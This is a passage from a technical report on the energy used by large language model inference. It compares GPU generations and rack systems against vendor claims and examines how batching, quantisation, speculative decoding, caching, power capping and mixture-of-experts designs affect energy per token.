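Most of the notable exceptions came at the tightest latency limit, 50 milliseconds per token. Two H100s running Qwen 3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, with a batch of 128 requests used less energy than one B200 with a batch of 64. Two chips that share each step finish it sooner, so they can run a larger, more efficient batch within the limit. Eight H100s running Qwen 3 235B in 8-bit form with a batch of 192 used 33% less energy than two B200s with a batch of 64. At looser limits, the B200s could also run large batches and used less energy than the H100s.

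Splitting a model across chips also uses extra energy, because the chips have to exchange partial results and wait for one another, and each has less work to do. At a fixed batch size, adding GPUs raised energy per token in every B200 case and in 93% of the H100 cases. Large models fit on fewer B200s than H100s, which can avoid some of this extra energy use.

Adding chips saves energy only when it makes room for a larger batch. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b barely fits on one H100, which could serve only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could serve 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68%. One B200 had room for 3,072 requests, so a second one only added overhead. In a comparison of one H100 with one B200, the newer chip would therefore appear responsible for a large saving that a second H100 could also have delivered.

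Small models are the other exception. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, fits on one H100 and leaves much of a B200 unused. This wastes energy because an idle B200 draws nearly twice as much power as an idle H100. Chung and colleagues left models that take images or video as input out of the chip comparison because the CPUs that prepare those inputs often limited the GPU's speed.

### Older chips and other benchmarks

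In 2023 Samsi and colleagues compared the A100 with its predecessor, the V100. *TokenPowerBench*, by Niu, Zhang and colleagues, reports that Samsi's team measured power with the accelerators' own sensors and left out the rest of the server. The 2023 study is an early precedent for the H100 and B200 tests, but its figures can't be joined with the newer ones into a long series, because the models and serving software have changed as well as the chips.

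Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, covered more chip generations. They made over 32,500 measurements on 21 GPU configurations, using five types of chip rented from Google Cloud: the V100, T4, L4, A100 and H100. They started from 55 published models and altered features such as the number of layers to get 155 designs. They wanted a formula that predicts the energy a prompt uses from the model's structure and the chip's memory, speed and rated power.

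Caravaca and colleagues chose not to analyse how fast each chip produced tokens, so their data cannot show which chip uses less energy at a given response speed. Comparisons between chips also need prompts of the same length. On an A100, a 30-billion-parameter model used 0.0137 Wh to read 100 tokens and write 100. With a 900-token prompt and an answer of the same length, it used 0.08 Wh, nearly six times as much.

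MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, would in principle be better for comparisons over time, because testers use precise external meters instead of the chips' sensors. But Niu, Zhang and colleagues point out that it mostly covers single machines and models much smaller than the largest in use. It also treats a language model like any other machine-learning program and omits techniques specific to serving one, such as splitting it across chips. It is therefore of limited help in tracking large language models, whose biggest recent gains depend on connecting many chips.

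### Claims for whole racks

NVIDIA claims far larger gains for its rack-scale systems. Hopper GPUs normally run in servers of eight, while the GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The GB300 NVL72 does the same with the later Blackwell Ultra GPU.

When NVIDIA launched the GB200 NVL72 in 2024, it projected that the system would be 25 times as energy-efficient as H100 servers, assuming prompts of 32,768 tokens and a speed of 20 tokens a second per user. NVIDIA has since advertised 10 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt for the GB200 NVL72 on mixture-of-experts models. In June, NVIDIA (2026) raised the figure to "up to 50x" for the GB300 NVL72. *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, also from NVIDIA, gives the GB300 NVL72 up to 25 times Hopper's performance per watt on DeepSeek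 V4 Pro, up to 20 times on GLM5.1 and up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6.

All three models are large Chinese open models, and NVIDIA's comparisons use data from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. SemiAnalysis repeatedly runs popular open models on hundreds of chips with current serving software, so anyone can check the vendors' claims against the results. These results support gains of this size, but only for particular models at particular speeds.

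### Response speed

The energy efficiency gap between two chip generations widens as each user is served faster. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that H100 servers running gpt-oss-120b at 90 tokens a second per user produced 900,000 tokens a second per megawatt, while B200 servers produced 2.8 million. Counting the power allotted to the whole site, that is 1.1 joules per token for the H100 and 0.36 for the B200. At 180 tokens a second per user, the B200's advantage rose from about 3-fold to 7-fold.

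*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found a steeper rise with large mixture-of-experts models. The table shows both sets of results, some of which are per megawatt and others per dollar or per GPU.

| Newer system | Older chip | Tokens a second per user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | H200 | 30 | 8× per megawatt |
| Blackwell racks | H100 | 40 | 9.7× per dollar |
| B200 | H100 | 90 | 3× per megawatt |
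| Blackwell racks | H100 | 116 | 65× per dollar |
| GB300 NVL72 | H100 | 116 | 100× per GPU |
| B200 | H100 | 180 | 7× per megawatt |

In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Near its top speed per user, a chip serves very few users at once, and its energy per token rises sharply. Older chips reach that point at lower speeds. If chips are compared at a speed just below the H100's limit, the newer chip's advantage can be almost any size. Above that limit, no ratio can be calculated because the H100 cannot run that fast.

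The latency limits in *Where Do the Joules Go?* correspond to speeds of 4 to 20 tokens a second per user, slower than in any row of the table. These slower speeds probably explain much of the difference between the 1.5-fold gain that Chung and colleagues measured and the 3-fold gain in InferenceMAX.

The relevant gain therefore depends on the speeds people buy. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 delivered around 35 tokens a second. At that speed the benchmark supports a gain of roughly 8 to 10 times over Hopper, close to NVIDIA's claim for the GB200 NVL72 and far below 50 times. A gain of 8 times over two years would still be about 180% a year, against 24% for the single-chip comparison. There is also a market for faster service. Chen and colleagues put the practical range for gpt-oss-120b at 150 to 200 tokens a second.

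### The model, the number format and the links between chips

Racks do best with large mixture-of-experts models because the chips must read most of the parameters at every step. Each token uses only a few of the model's experts, but a large batch uses most of them. In an example from Patel and colleagues, 32 GPUs share one copy of DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion parameters, and each GPU reads only 21 billion. Five separate groups of eight GPUs need five copies and together read 3.35 trillion parameters. Sharing a single copy among many chips allows a larger batch per read, which saves energy in decode.

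When GPUs share a copy of the model, each must send tokens to the others at every expert layer. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second in each direction for each GPU, while the networks between ordinary servers typically carry 50 to 100. NVLink connects Hopper GPUs only in groups of eight, but it can connect all the GPUs in a 72-GPU rack.

The rack's advantage is largest at moderate speeds. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a GPU in a B200 server. At 130 tokens a second the two were nearly equal, because the small batches fitted on eight GPUs. The hundredfold figure at 116 tokens a second is therefore probably due more to the H100 nearing its limit than to the rack.

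Differences in number format add to the gap. The 100-fold gain compares 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300 with 8-bit on the H100, and Patel and colleagues found a maximum of 65-fold with 8 bits on both. The 8-fold gain over the H200 also compares 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, and it compares a rack that ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs with a single server that ran both on the same GPUs. An operator who moves from one setup to the other does get the gain, but the newer chip accounts for only part of it.

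SemiAnalysis itself raised this objection in 2024 to NVIDIA's promise that its new chip would reach up to 30 times the H100's speed. It said NVIDIA had compared a worst case for the older chips with a reasonable case for the new one. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues conceded that NVIDIA had, if anything, promised too little. They measured gains above 30-fold even when the H100 used the same modern serving techniques, including separate GPUs for prefill and decode.

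In *AgentX*, an August 2026 test that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that ordinary eight-GPU servers produced more tokens per dollar than Blackwell racks when running MiniMax M3, a 432-billion-parameter model. They attributed this partly to a bottleneck in the racks' routing software and partly to a lack of tuned programs for spreading the model over many chips.

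### Software written for the newer chip

A chip's test results also depend on the software available for it at the time, so InferenceX reruns its tests as software changes. Patel and colleagues found that output per GPU on the B200 had doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while the output of one well-tuned H200 setup had not changed. NVIDIA reported that updates to its own serving software cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120b at 100 tokens a second per user from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months. It also reported that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 rose by up to five times in one month.

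These gains came with no new hardware, so a comparison made a few months after a chip's release can understate its advantage. Later comparisons can overstate it, because engineers stop tuning software for old chips. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, ran poorly on Hopper in the AgentX tests. SemiAnalysis wrote in *Kimi K3 on AgentX* that this was because nobody had written the software Hopper needs for that model. Hopper had run DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept working on the software. Quilici and colleagues still found the H200, a Hopper chip, competitive with the newer B200 on performance per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 at low load.

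Software can also raise the top speeds that exaggerate these ratios. TileRT, a program that keeps the whole model running continuously on the GPU instead of launching thousands of small jobs, generated 340 tokens a second for a single user on eight B200s. The previous best result in the same test of the model GLM-5 was 181, on a newer GB300 rack. TileRT could serve only one request at a time, so its energy per token would be high.

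### Provisioned and measured power

To calculate InferenceX's tokens per megawatt, Chen and colleagues added up the rated power of every component in a data centre, plus cooling and distribution losses, and divided the measured output by the total. They acknowledged that chips in decode draw less than their rating and said they planned to measure actual power later. By August 2026 the site also published some measured figures. According to SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, the figures based on rated power cover the whole facility and the measured ones cover only the chips, so the two are not interchangeable.

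Provisioned power is the right measure for an operator whose grid connection is full, since the connection must cover the maximum draw, but it is only a rough guide to energy per token. If the H100s in a test drew 60% of their rating and the B200s 80%, a threefold gain in throughput per provisioned megawatt would be only a 2.25-fold gain in tokens per joule. If both drew the same share, the two gains would be equal.

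Gains per megawatt are smaller than gains per GPU because newer GPUs draw more power. If a GPU in a GB300 rack needs twice the power of an H100, counting each GPU's share of the other equipment in its rack or server, a 100-fold gain per GPU becomes a 50-fold gain per megawatt. That would be enough to produce NVIDIA's headline figure, at a speed where the H100 performs very poorly.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) provides a check based on measured power. The benchmark replays the work of coding agents, with prompts averaging about 27,000 tokens, and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting set speed limits. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Blackwell systems served many more agents per megawatt than Hopper systems, and the news site gentic.news reported a 20-fold lead for the GB300. The gap therefore does not come only from using rated power in the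 comparison.

The comparison still favours the newer systems in two ways. NVIDIA supplied the tuned settings for the Blackwell systems, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's settings itself and cautioned that the chip might have more room to improve. The power figures also cover only the GPUs and their memory, not a rack's processors and network switches.

The latest claim is for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* put the Vera Rubin NVL72 at up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72 on agent workloads. NVIDIA measured this itself with the AgentX test, on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review the results. On dense 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin's gain per watt is about 83% by SemiAnalysis figures, so most of a 30-fold gain would have to come from memory, links, software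 and the choice of speed. This claim and the earlier 50-fold one don't combine into a 1,500-fold improvement on Hopper, because they are maxima from different tests, and no single model at a single speed has shown such a gain.

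## Laboratory tests of serving software

Energy per token also depends on the software that runs the model. Researchers test this by changing only the software or its settings. As a baseline they usually use Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face that developers often use to try out models, and they usually compare it with vLLM, an open-source program that serves many users at once.

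### Continuous batching

A simple server collects requests into a batch, runs them together and starts the next batch when the longest answer is finished. Requests with shorter answers leave their places empty until then. In BurstGPT, a log of real chatbot requests, the median answer is 7 tokens and the mean is 35, but one answer in a hundred is longer than 478. A fixed batch of a few hundred such requests would probably run for more than 478 steps, and the average place would produce a token in about 7% of them.

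With continuous batching, the scheduler removes finished requests after every decode step and admits waiting ones, so the chip serves a nearly full batch each time it reads the model's parameters. Niu, Sencer and colleagues removed requests from a running batch in controlled tests, and their formula, which predicts energy from bytes read and time taken, stayed accurate without refitting. A batch with empty places therefore uses about as much energy as one that started with fewer requests.

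Fixed batches also waste work on prompts, because the software pads shorter prompts with blank tokens to match the longest. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with fixed batches. Energy per output token fell as the batch grew, but energy per real prompt token was lowest with 2 requests per batch and almost 25% higher with 16, partly because the chip was processing the padding.

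Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that continuous batching used less energy than fixed batches when batches were large, but with small batches the scheduling overhead outweighed the gain. The requests in each test came from a single dataset and had fairly similar lengths, so the result probably understates the benefit for a public service.

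Delavande and colleagues measured a much larger gain by starting from a system with no batching. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.12 Wh per request when Transformers handled requests one at a time. With Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's serving program with continuous batching, it used 0.0096 Wh, or 12.5 times less. They also reported 0.0011 Wh, about 100 times below the baseline, when requests arrived exactly 500 milliseconds apart. This last figure cannot be the chip's full energy use, because it equals about 4 joules per request, or an average of 8 watts at two requests a second, and they report that an H100 draws around 120 watts when idle. The 12.5-fold gain is plausible, but no busy service would handle requests one at a time.

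Chung and colleagues measured a three- to fivefold energy saving in January 2026. Their vLLM baseline already used continuous batching, so the saving came from larger batches alone. On one B200, the gain for Qwen 3 Coder 30B levelled off at a batch size of around 512 requests. DeepSeek R1, running on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

Bigger batches lengthen the wait between tokens, which matters more for some uses than for others. As Chung and colleagues argued in their 2025 benchmark paper, people reading a chat reply don't notice a delay as long as the text appears faster than they can read. But code is usually useful only when complete, so a programmer has to wait for every token.

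Batching helps prefill less, because a single long prompt can keep the arithmetic units busy. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that adding prompt tokens raised the number processed per joule only until arithmetic became the limit.

### Managing the key-value cache

Memory limits the batch size, since every request needs its own key-value cache. The length of an answer is not known in advance, so older software reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, sized for the longest answer allowed. If the limit is 2,048 tokens and the average request uses 512, three-quarters of that memory stays empty. PagedAttention, the method behind vLLM, splits the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows, much as an operating system assigns memory to programs. In this example, the same chip could hold up to four times as many requests.

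A larger model can use less energy per request than a smaller one if its cache takes less memory, because it can then handle more requests in a batch. Chung and colleagues (2025) compared two Microsoft models on an A100, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small with 7 billion. Mini's cache took three times as much memory, so it reached its maximum batch size sooner, and at large batch sizes Small used less energy per request.

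In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues ran ten open models on four H100s with different serving programs. vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM used 25–40% less energy per token than Transformers, although they used about three times as much energy in prefill. If prefill took 10% of the energy under Transformers, tripling it would add 20% to the original total, so a net saving of 30% would require decode energy to fall by more than half. With one-word answers, they could use more energy than Transformers.

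### Quantisation in practice

Chips with circuits for 8-bit numbers use much less energy for 8-bit arithmetic than for 16-bit arithmetic, but a service gets that saving only if its batches are large enough. In a 2026 study, Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models at equal batch sizes.

| Requests in the batch | 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy | Range | Median change in time per token |
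|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | +30% | +13% to +56% | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% | −11% |

An 8-bit model needs extra steps to convert and rescale numbers, which take a larger share of the time when the batch is small. The 8-bit circuits are also faster, so a small batch leaves more of their capacity idle while the chip keeps drawing its constant power. For Qwen 3 235B on eight H100s, the 8-bit version used more energy at batch sizes up to 16 and less at 32 and above.

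Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 also frees memory for larger batches, an indirect benefit that the table leaves out because it compares equal batch sizes. Qwen 3 235B takes about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 235 at 8 bits. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the 8-bit version leaves about 405 gigabytes for caches instead of 170, before other overheads. An operator could therefore run a batch more than twice as large.

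Delavande and colleagues obtained much worse results with bitsandbytes, a popular library that compresses trained models. In decode, its 8-bit format often used two to three times as much energy as 32-bit numbers, and its 4-bit format used about the same as 32-bit. The library unpacks the compressed numbers before or during the calculation, which adds many small jobs, and the GPU idles at around 120 watts between them. With shorter formats, prefill on the larger models used as little as a quarter of the energy it used with 32-bit numbers. However, most of that saving is already in the usual baseline, because services normally run models in 16-bit or shorter formats.

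A flaw in the serving software can also cancel the energy savings from using fewer bits. The 8-bit version of Qwen 3 Coder 480B used more energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size Chung and colleagues tried. At the time, vLLM could not split that version's attention calculation (the part of the model that uses the key-value cache) across GPUs, so each GPU handled its own requests. GPUs with shorter texts then had to wait for the slowest GPU at every step.

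### Speculative decoding

Ordinary decoding reads all the active parameters to produce one token per request. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from each read. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first mismatch and takes the next token from the large model's calculation.

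If each drafted token passes the check with probability p, and the draft model writes k tokens at a time, the average yield is:

Tokens per check = (1 − p^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − p)

Fernandez and colleagues drafted four tokens at a time, so the large model had to compute five positions per check. This gives:

| Chance that a drafted token passes | Tokens per check | Positions computed per token kept |
|---|---|---|
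| 50% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 1.2 |

If a draft model proposes four tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with 80% probability, the large model reads its parameters about once every 3.4 tokens instead of once per token, but does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. The draft model's work is extra. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model drafting for an 8-billion-parameter one reads half as many parameters in its four passes as the large model reads in one.

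Fernandez and colleagues tested that pairing and another, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafted for a 32-billion-parameter one. Speculative decoding cut energy use by up to 29% at batch sizes of 16 or less, but used about 26% more energy than ordinary decoding at a batch size of 128.

The reversal happens partly because reading parameters takes a smaller share of the energy in large batches. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, the estimate in the chapter on chip design puts that share at about 96% of decode energy when a request runs alone, but only about 27% in a batch of 64. Requests in a large batch already share the reads, so speculative decoding has less energy to save, while rejected tokens still require arithmetic and memory traffic. Arithmetic usually limits the chip's speed in large batches, so speculative decoding also makes answers slower, as Fernandez and colleagues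 note. It mainly helps services that run small batches.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

When one chip handles both prefill and decode, a long new prompt can delay the next token for everyone already receiving an answer. Operators can limit that delay by processing prompts in smaller pieces or running smaller batches. They can also run the two phases on different machines, a method called disaggregated serving. Each group of machines can then use the batch size, clock speed and type of chip that suit its phase.

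The prefill machine has to send the key-value cache to the decode machine, but this takes little energy. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a 4,000-token prompt produces 1.3 gigabytes. Even if the network used 50 pJ per bit, the transfer would take about half a joule. The arithmetic for reading the prompt would take about 290 joules, assuming two operations per parameter for each token and the H100's estimated 0.52 pJ per operation.

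Idle machines are a bigger risk because their GPUs still draw power. If users suddenly send longer prompts and want shorter answers, the decode machines run out of work while requests queue for the prefill machines. Large services can move machines between the two groups as traffic changes, but a small one may not have enough traffic to keep both groups busy.

There is less evidence on how disaggregated serving affects energy than on how it affects speed. The method needs at least two GPUs, so a fair test compares it with two GPUs that each run both phases. Fernandez and colleagues did not test it, and in 2025 they listed it among techniques designed for speed whose effect on energy was unclear. In the SemiAnalysis tests of whole racks, an eightfold gain came from disaggregation combined with a newer chip and shorter numbers, so the contribution of disaggregation alone is unknown.

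### Reusing cached prompts

Many requests begin with the same text. A company's chatbot may put the same page of instructions before every question, and an AI agent resends the growing record of its work each time it calls the model. Prompt caching keeps the key-value cache of that shared text after a request ends, so the next request can skip most of prefill.

Suppose an agent calls a model 40 times and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Without cache reuse, the model processes 1,000 tokens on the first call, 2,000 on the second and 40,000 on the last, or 820,000 in total. With reuse, it processes only the 40,000 new tokens. At an estimated 0.01 joules or so per prompt token for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, prefill energy falls from about 8,200 joules to about 400. Decode energy stays the same because generating each new token still requires reading the whole cache.

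Caching saves energy only when the new text begins the same way as the stored text. Each token's stored results depend on all the tokens before it, so a change near the start, such as a new date in the instructions, makes the stored results for everything after it unusable. Caches also take up memory that a larger batch could use. Servers can move them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and load them back when needed, which usually takes far less energy than recomputing them.

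### Power capping

Operators can set a maximum power for each GPU. When the chip reaches the limit, it lowers its clock speed and usually its voltage, so each operation takes less energy. But the work takes longer, which adds to the energy used by the chip's constant power draw. If the limit is too low, the extra time adds more energy than the lower voltage saves. Decode usually suits power capping because the arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for memory, so a slower clock delays the answer only a little.

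In 2023, Samsi and colleagues tested power limits on A100 GPUs running a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Lowering the limit from 250 to 175 watts slowed answers by about 7% and cut the GPUs' energy use by about 23%. At 150 watts, the slowdown grew to about 19%.

The energy saving for a whole server is smaller than for its accelerators alone. In the hypothetical 10-kilowatt server, the accelerators draw 7 kilowatts and the rest of the equipment draws 3. If the accelerators use 23% less energy for the same work, but the other equipment runs 7% longer, the server uses about 14% less energy.

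A power cap has no effect if it is set above what the chip actually draws. Chung and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B drew much less than the maximum power of both the A100 and the H100, while an image generator drew close to the maximum. Neither Fernandez and colleagues nor the 2026 ML.ENERGY study varied power limits or clock speeds, so their results do not include savings from lowering them.

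### Tuned software against a plain baseline

Fernandez and colleagues also estimated how much energy the software techniques together save on realistic requests. They took three logs of real traffic, BurstGPT and two from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and grouped the requests by prompt and answer length. They measured the energy for each group on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, using the largest batch that fitted. They compared plain PyTorch, the programming framework on which Transformers runs, with vLLM. As a reference, they calculated the energy the chip would use if it ran constantly at its full rated speed and power.

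| Requests | Mean prompt | Mean answer | Plain PyTorch, relative to the ideal | vLLM, relative to the ideal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT | 257 tokens | 35 tokens | 6.1× | 1.64× | 73% |
| Azure conversations | 1,632 | 106 | 5.9× | 1.64× | 72% |
| Azure code | 2,511 | 23 | 2.0× | 1.27× | 38% |

A 73% saving means that the same energy did 3.7 times as much work. The saving on code requests was only 38%, or 1.6 times as much work per joule, probably because almost all of the work was reading long prompts. Plain software already uses the chip fairly well in this stage, called prefill, so vLLM had less waste to remove.

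These tests processed requests offline, with no limit on how long a user might wait, so the batches could be as large as memory allowed. A live service with strict limits on response time would run smaller batches. The tests also counted only GPU energy and left out requests with very long prompts or answers.

The results also depended on the chip. Compilation, which combines the model's operations into faster programs in advance, improved plain PyTorch by 30% on an A100, 13% on an RTX 6000 Ada and 2% on the A6000. A fast chip finishes each small job sooner and then waits longer for the ordinary processor to launch the next one, so it gains more from software that launches fewer jobs. The main comparison ran on the A6000, so the same changes may save more on a data-centre chip.

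The savings from software therefore depend heavily on the starting point:

| Study | Starting point | Changed to | Energy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu, Zhang and colleagues | Transformers on four H100s | vLLM or TensorRT-LLM | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Plain PyTorch on an A6000 | vLLM | 1.6 to 3.7 times |
| Chung and colleagues (2026) | vLLM with small batches | vLLM with large batches | 3 to 5 times |
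| Delavande and colleagues | One request at a time | Continuous batching | 12.5 times |

### Why the savings do not multiply

An operator who adopted several techniques could not multiply the gains in that table, because much of each gain comes from using the same idle capacity. At 2,000 tokens a second, the hypothetical server uses 2.3 joules per token, 2 of which come from its constant power draw. Suppose three software changes each double its output, and there is enough traffic to keep the server full.

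| Tokens per second | Energy per token | Saving from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.3 J | |
| 4,000 | 1.3 J | 43% |
| 8,000 | 0.8 J | 38% |
| 16,000 | 0.55 J | 31% |

Three successive savings of 43% would cut the energy per token to about 0.42 joules, but the server reaches only 0.55. Spreading its constant power over more tokens could never bring the figure below 0.3 joules, and the server can handle at most 20,000 tokens a second.

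Fernandez and colleagues measured how close real systems can come to such a limit. With vLLM, the code requests used 1.27 times the ideal energy, so perfect use of the chip would have saved only another 21%. For the chat requests, it would have saved about 39%.

Some techniques can still save energy on a saturated chip after batching has reached its limit. Prompt caching removes calculations that the chip would otherwise have to do, while 8-bit quantisation and power capping reduce the energy used per calculation. Quantisation saves the most on a saturated chip. Speculative decoding becomes less effective as batches grow, as the tests at batch sizes of 16 and 128 showed.

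Few studies have yet tested techniques in combination. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of 60 studies that combine different kinds of optimisation, found that only three combined changes to the model with changes to its deployment, and six also involved hardware. Model and deployment changes together cut energy by up to 52%, while accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. One system in the review, which combined parallel inference with several levels of cache, used 7.67 times less energy and ran 10.51 times faster. It must have drawn about 37% more power, since energy fell less than running time. The best published combinations come from different models and chips, so they do not show how much an average service could save.

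### Single gains and yearly progress

A service that moves from plain PyTorch to vLLM might use 3.7 times less energy, but it can make that move only once. If it switched in a single year, its energy efficiency would rise by 270% that year and not at all the next. Averaged over three years, the same improvement would look like a steady gain of about 55% a year.

Many of the largest improvements came close together. *Position* dates FlashAttention, PagedAttention and the spread of 8-bit and 4-bit formats to 2023 and 2024. FlashAttention reorders the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data between its memories. The paper's chart shows system efficiency rising more than tenfold from its 2020 level, but this is an illustrative index based on the dates of such improvements, not a measurement of one service over time. Most large operators have probably made these changes already,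 but smaller ones still running a model with default settings have not, so average efficiency across all users can keep improving for years after the best systems level off.

Operators can also save energy by tuning existing systems. Chung and colleagues' 2025 benchmark tool searches through settings such as batch size and number of GPUs and picks the combination that uses the least energy within a chosen response time. This sometimes saved more than 40% without changing the model's calculations. An operator can repeat the search when the software, traffic or chip changes, but most of the first saving is a one-time gain.

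Measuring yearly software progress directly requires running the same model on the same chip with successive versions of the software. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) introduced an analysis of this kind, *LLM Inference Energy: A Longitudinal Analysis*, on 10 February. The analysis follows a year of software optimisations for one fixed combination of model and hardware, so neither a new GPU nor a smaller model can account for any improvement. It also relates the changes in energy to measures of how the system runs. The result applies only to the combination tested, since software support for a newly released chip or model usually improves faster than support for an old one.

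When SemiAnalysis reran InferenceX, output per GPU improved on the B200 but not on a well-tuned H200 setup. The reruns did not record energy. Engineers were still adapting the software to the B200's design, which they had already done for the H200. A yearly rate based on the B200's first months would therefore overstate how fast software improves on a mature chip, and a rate based on the H200 alone would miss the gains made as software catches up with each new chip.

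## Comparisons of models at equal quality

Switching to a new model can make answers better or worse, while new serving software leaves them almost unchanged. Smaller models nearly always use less energy per token, so a fair comparison needs models that answer about equally well. Researchers usually judge answer quality by test scores. Newer models reach a given score with less computation because they use fewer parameters for each token, use forms of attention that need less computation, or are small models made more capable by better training.

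### Mixture of experts

In a conventional, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with many smaller networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs. Qwen 3 30B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and each token uses eight experts per layer, so only about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters are active for each token.

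In January 2026, Chung and colleagues found that the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as this mixture-of-experts model when both answered hard science questions on B200 GPUs at their most efficient settings. The mixture-of-experts model has about a tenth as many active parameters, so the saving was only about a third of what the parameter counts alone would suggest.

Part of the shortfall comes from attention, because each new token reads the same key-value cache whether or not the model uses experts, according to *The qs Inequality* (2026). The chip must also read every expert that any request in the batch needs. Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, counted these experts in Qwen 3 30B. The table converts their counts into gigabytes read per token, assuming 16-bit parameters.

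| Requests in the batch | Experts read per layer, out of 128 | Expert parameters read per token | Parameters read per token, dense 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.6 GB | 64 GB |
| 16 | 49 | 1.4 GB | 4.0 GB |
| 64 | 77 | 0.54 GB | 1.0 GB |

With one request, the chip reads about one-eighteenth as much weight data for the mixture of experts as for the dense model, but with 64 requests it reads more than half as much. In batches of several hundred, the chip probably reads nearly all the experts at every step, and most of the remaining saving is in arithmetic.

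Requests use the same experts more often than chance would predict. Choosing eight experts at random for each of 64 tokens would use about 126 of the 128. Pina and De Silva increased the overlap with a rule that keeps each token's top few experts and fills its other places only with experts already selected for the batch. On two workstation GPUs, this cut energy per token by 12% with 16 requests and 18% with 64. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's about 92% of the time, and its scores on two 500-question tests changed by no more than chance could explain.

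### Were the two models equally good?

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested both Qwen models on four sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered successfully, and includes a smaller dense model for comparison.

| Model | Chat | General reasoning | Broad knowledge | Graduate-level subjects |
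|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 30B (3B active) | 47.3 | 64.3 | 76.9 | 57.4 |
| Dense, 32B | 76.1 | 69.7 | 77.9 | 56.5 |
| Dense, 14B | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 56.2 |

The mixture of experts matched the 32-billion-parameter model on knowledge and graduate-level questions, which are closest to those Chung and colleagues used, so 3.56-fold is a reasonable estimate of the energy saving at equal quality. It did much worse than the 32-billion model in chat, and its overall average (61.5%) was close to that of the 14-billion model (60.2%). If the energy per token of dense models rises in proportion to their size, the saving against the 14-billion model would be only about 1.6-fold.

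*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, the review of 60 studies, cites measurements in which Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture of experts, used about as much energy per token as a dense model with 8 billion parameters. It used two to three times less than dense models of similar accuracy, a range that falls between the two figures above.

### Why total size still matters

The router in a mixture-of-experts model can choose any expert for the next token, so all of them must stay in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen 3 30B takes about 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving about 20 for key-value caches. A dense model with 3 billion parameters would leave about 74 gigabytes. Qwen 3 30B can therefore serve far fewer requests at once on that chip, unless the operator adds a second chip or stores the parameters in fewer bits.

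Large mixture-of-experts models need several chips just to hold their parameters, which raises energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 235B, with 22 billion active parameters, used more energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model, even though it does less arithmetic per token. They expected a dense model with 235 billion parameters to use far more than either.

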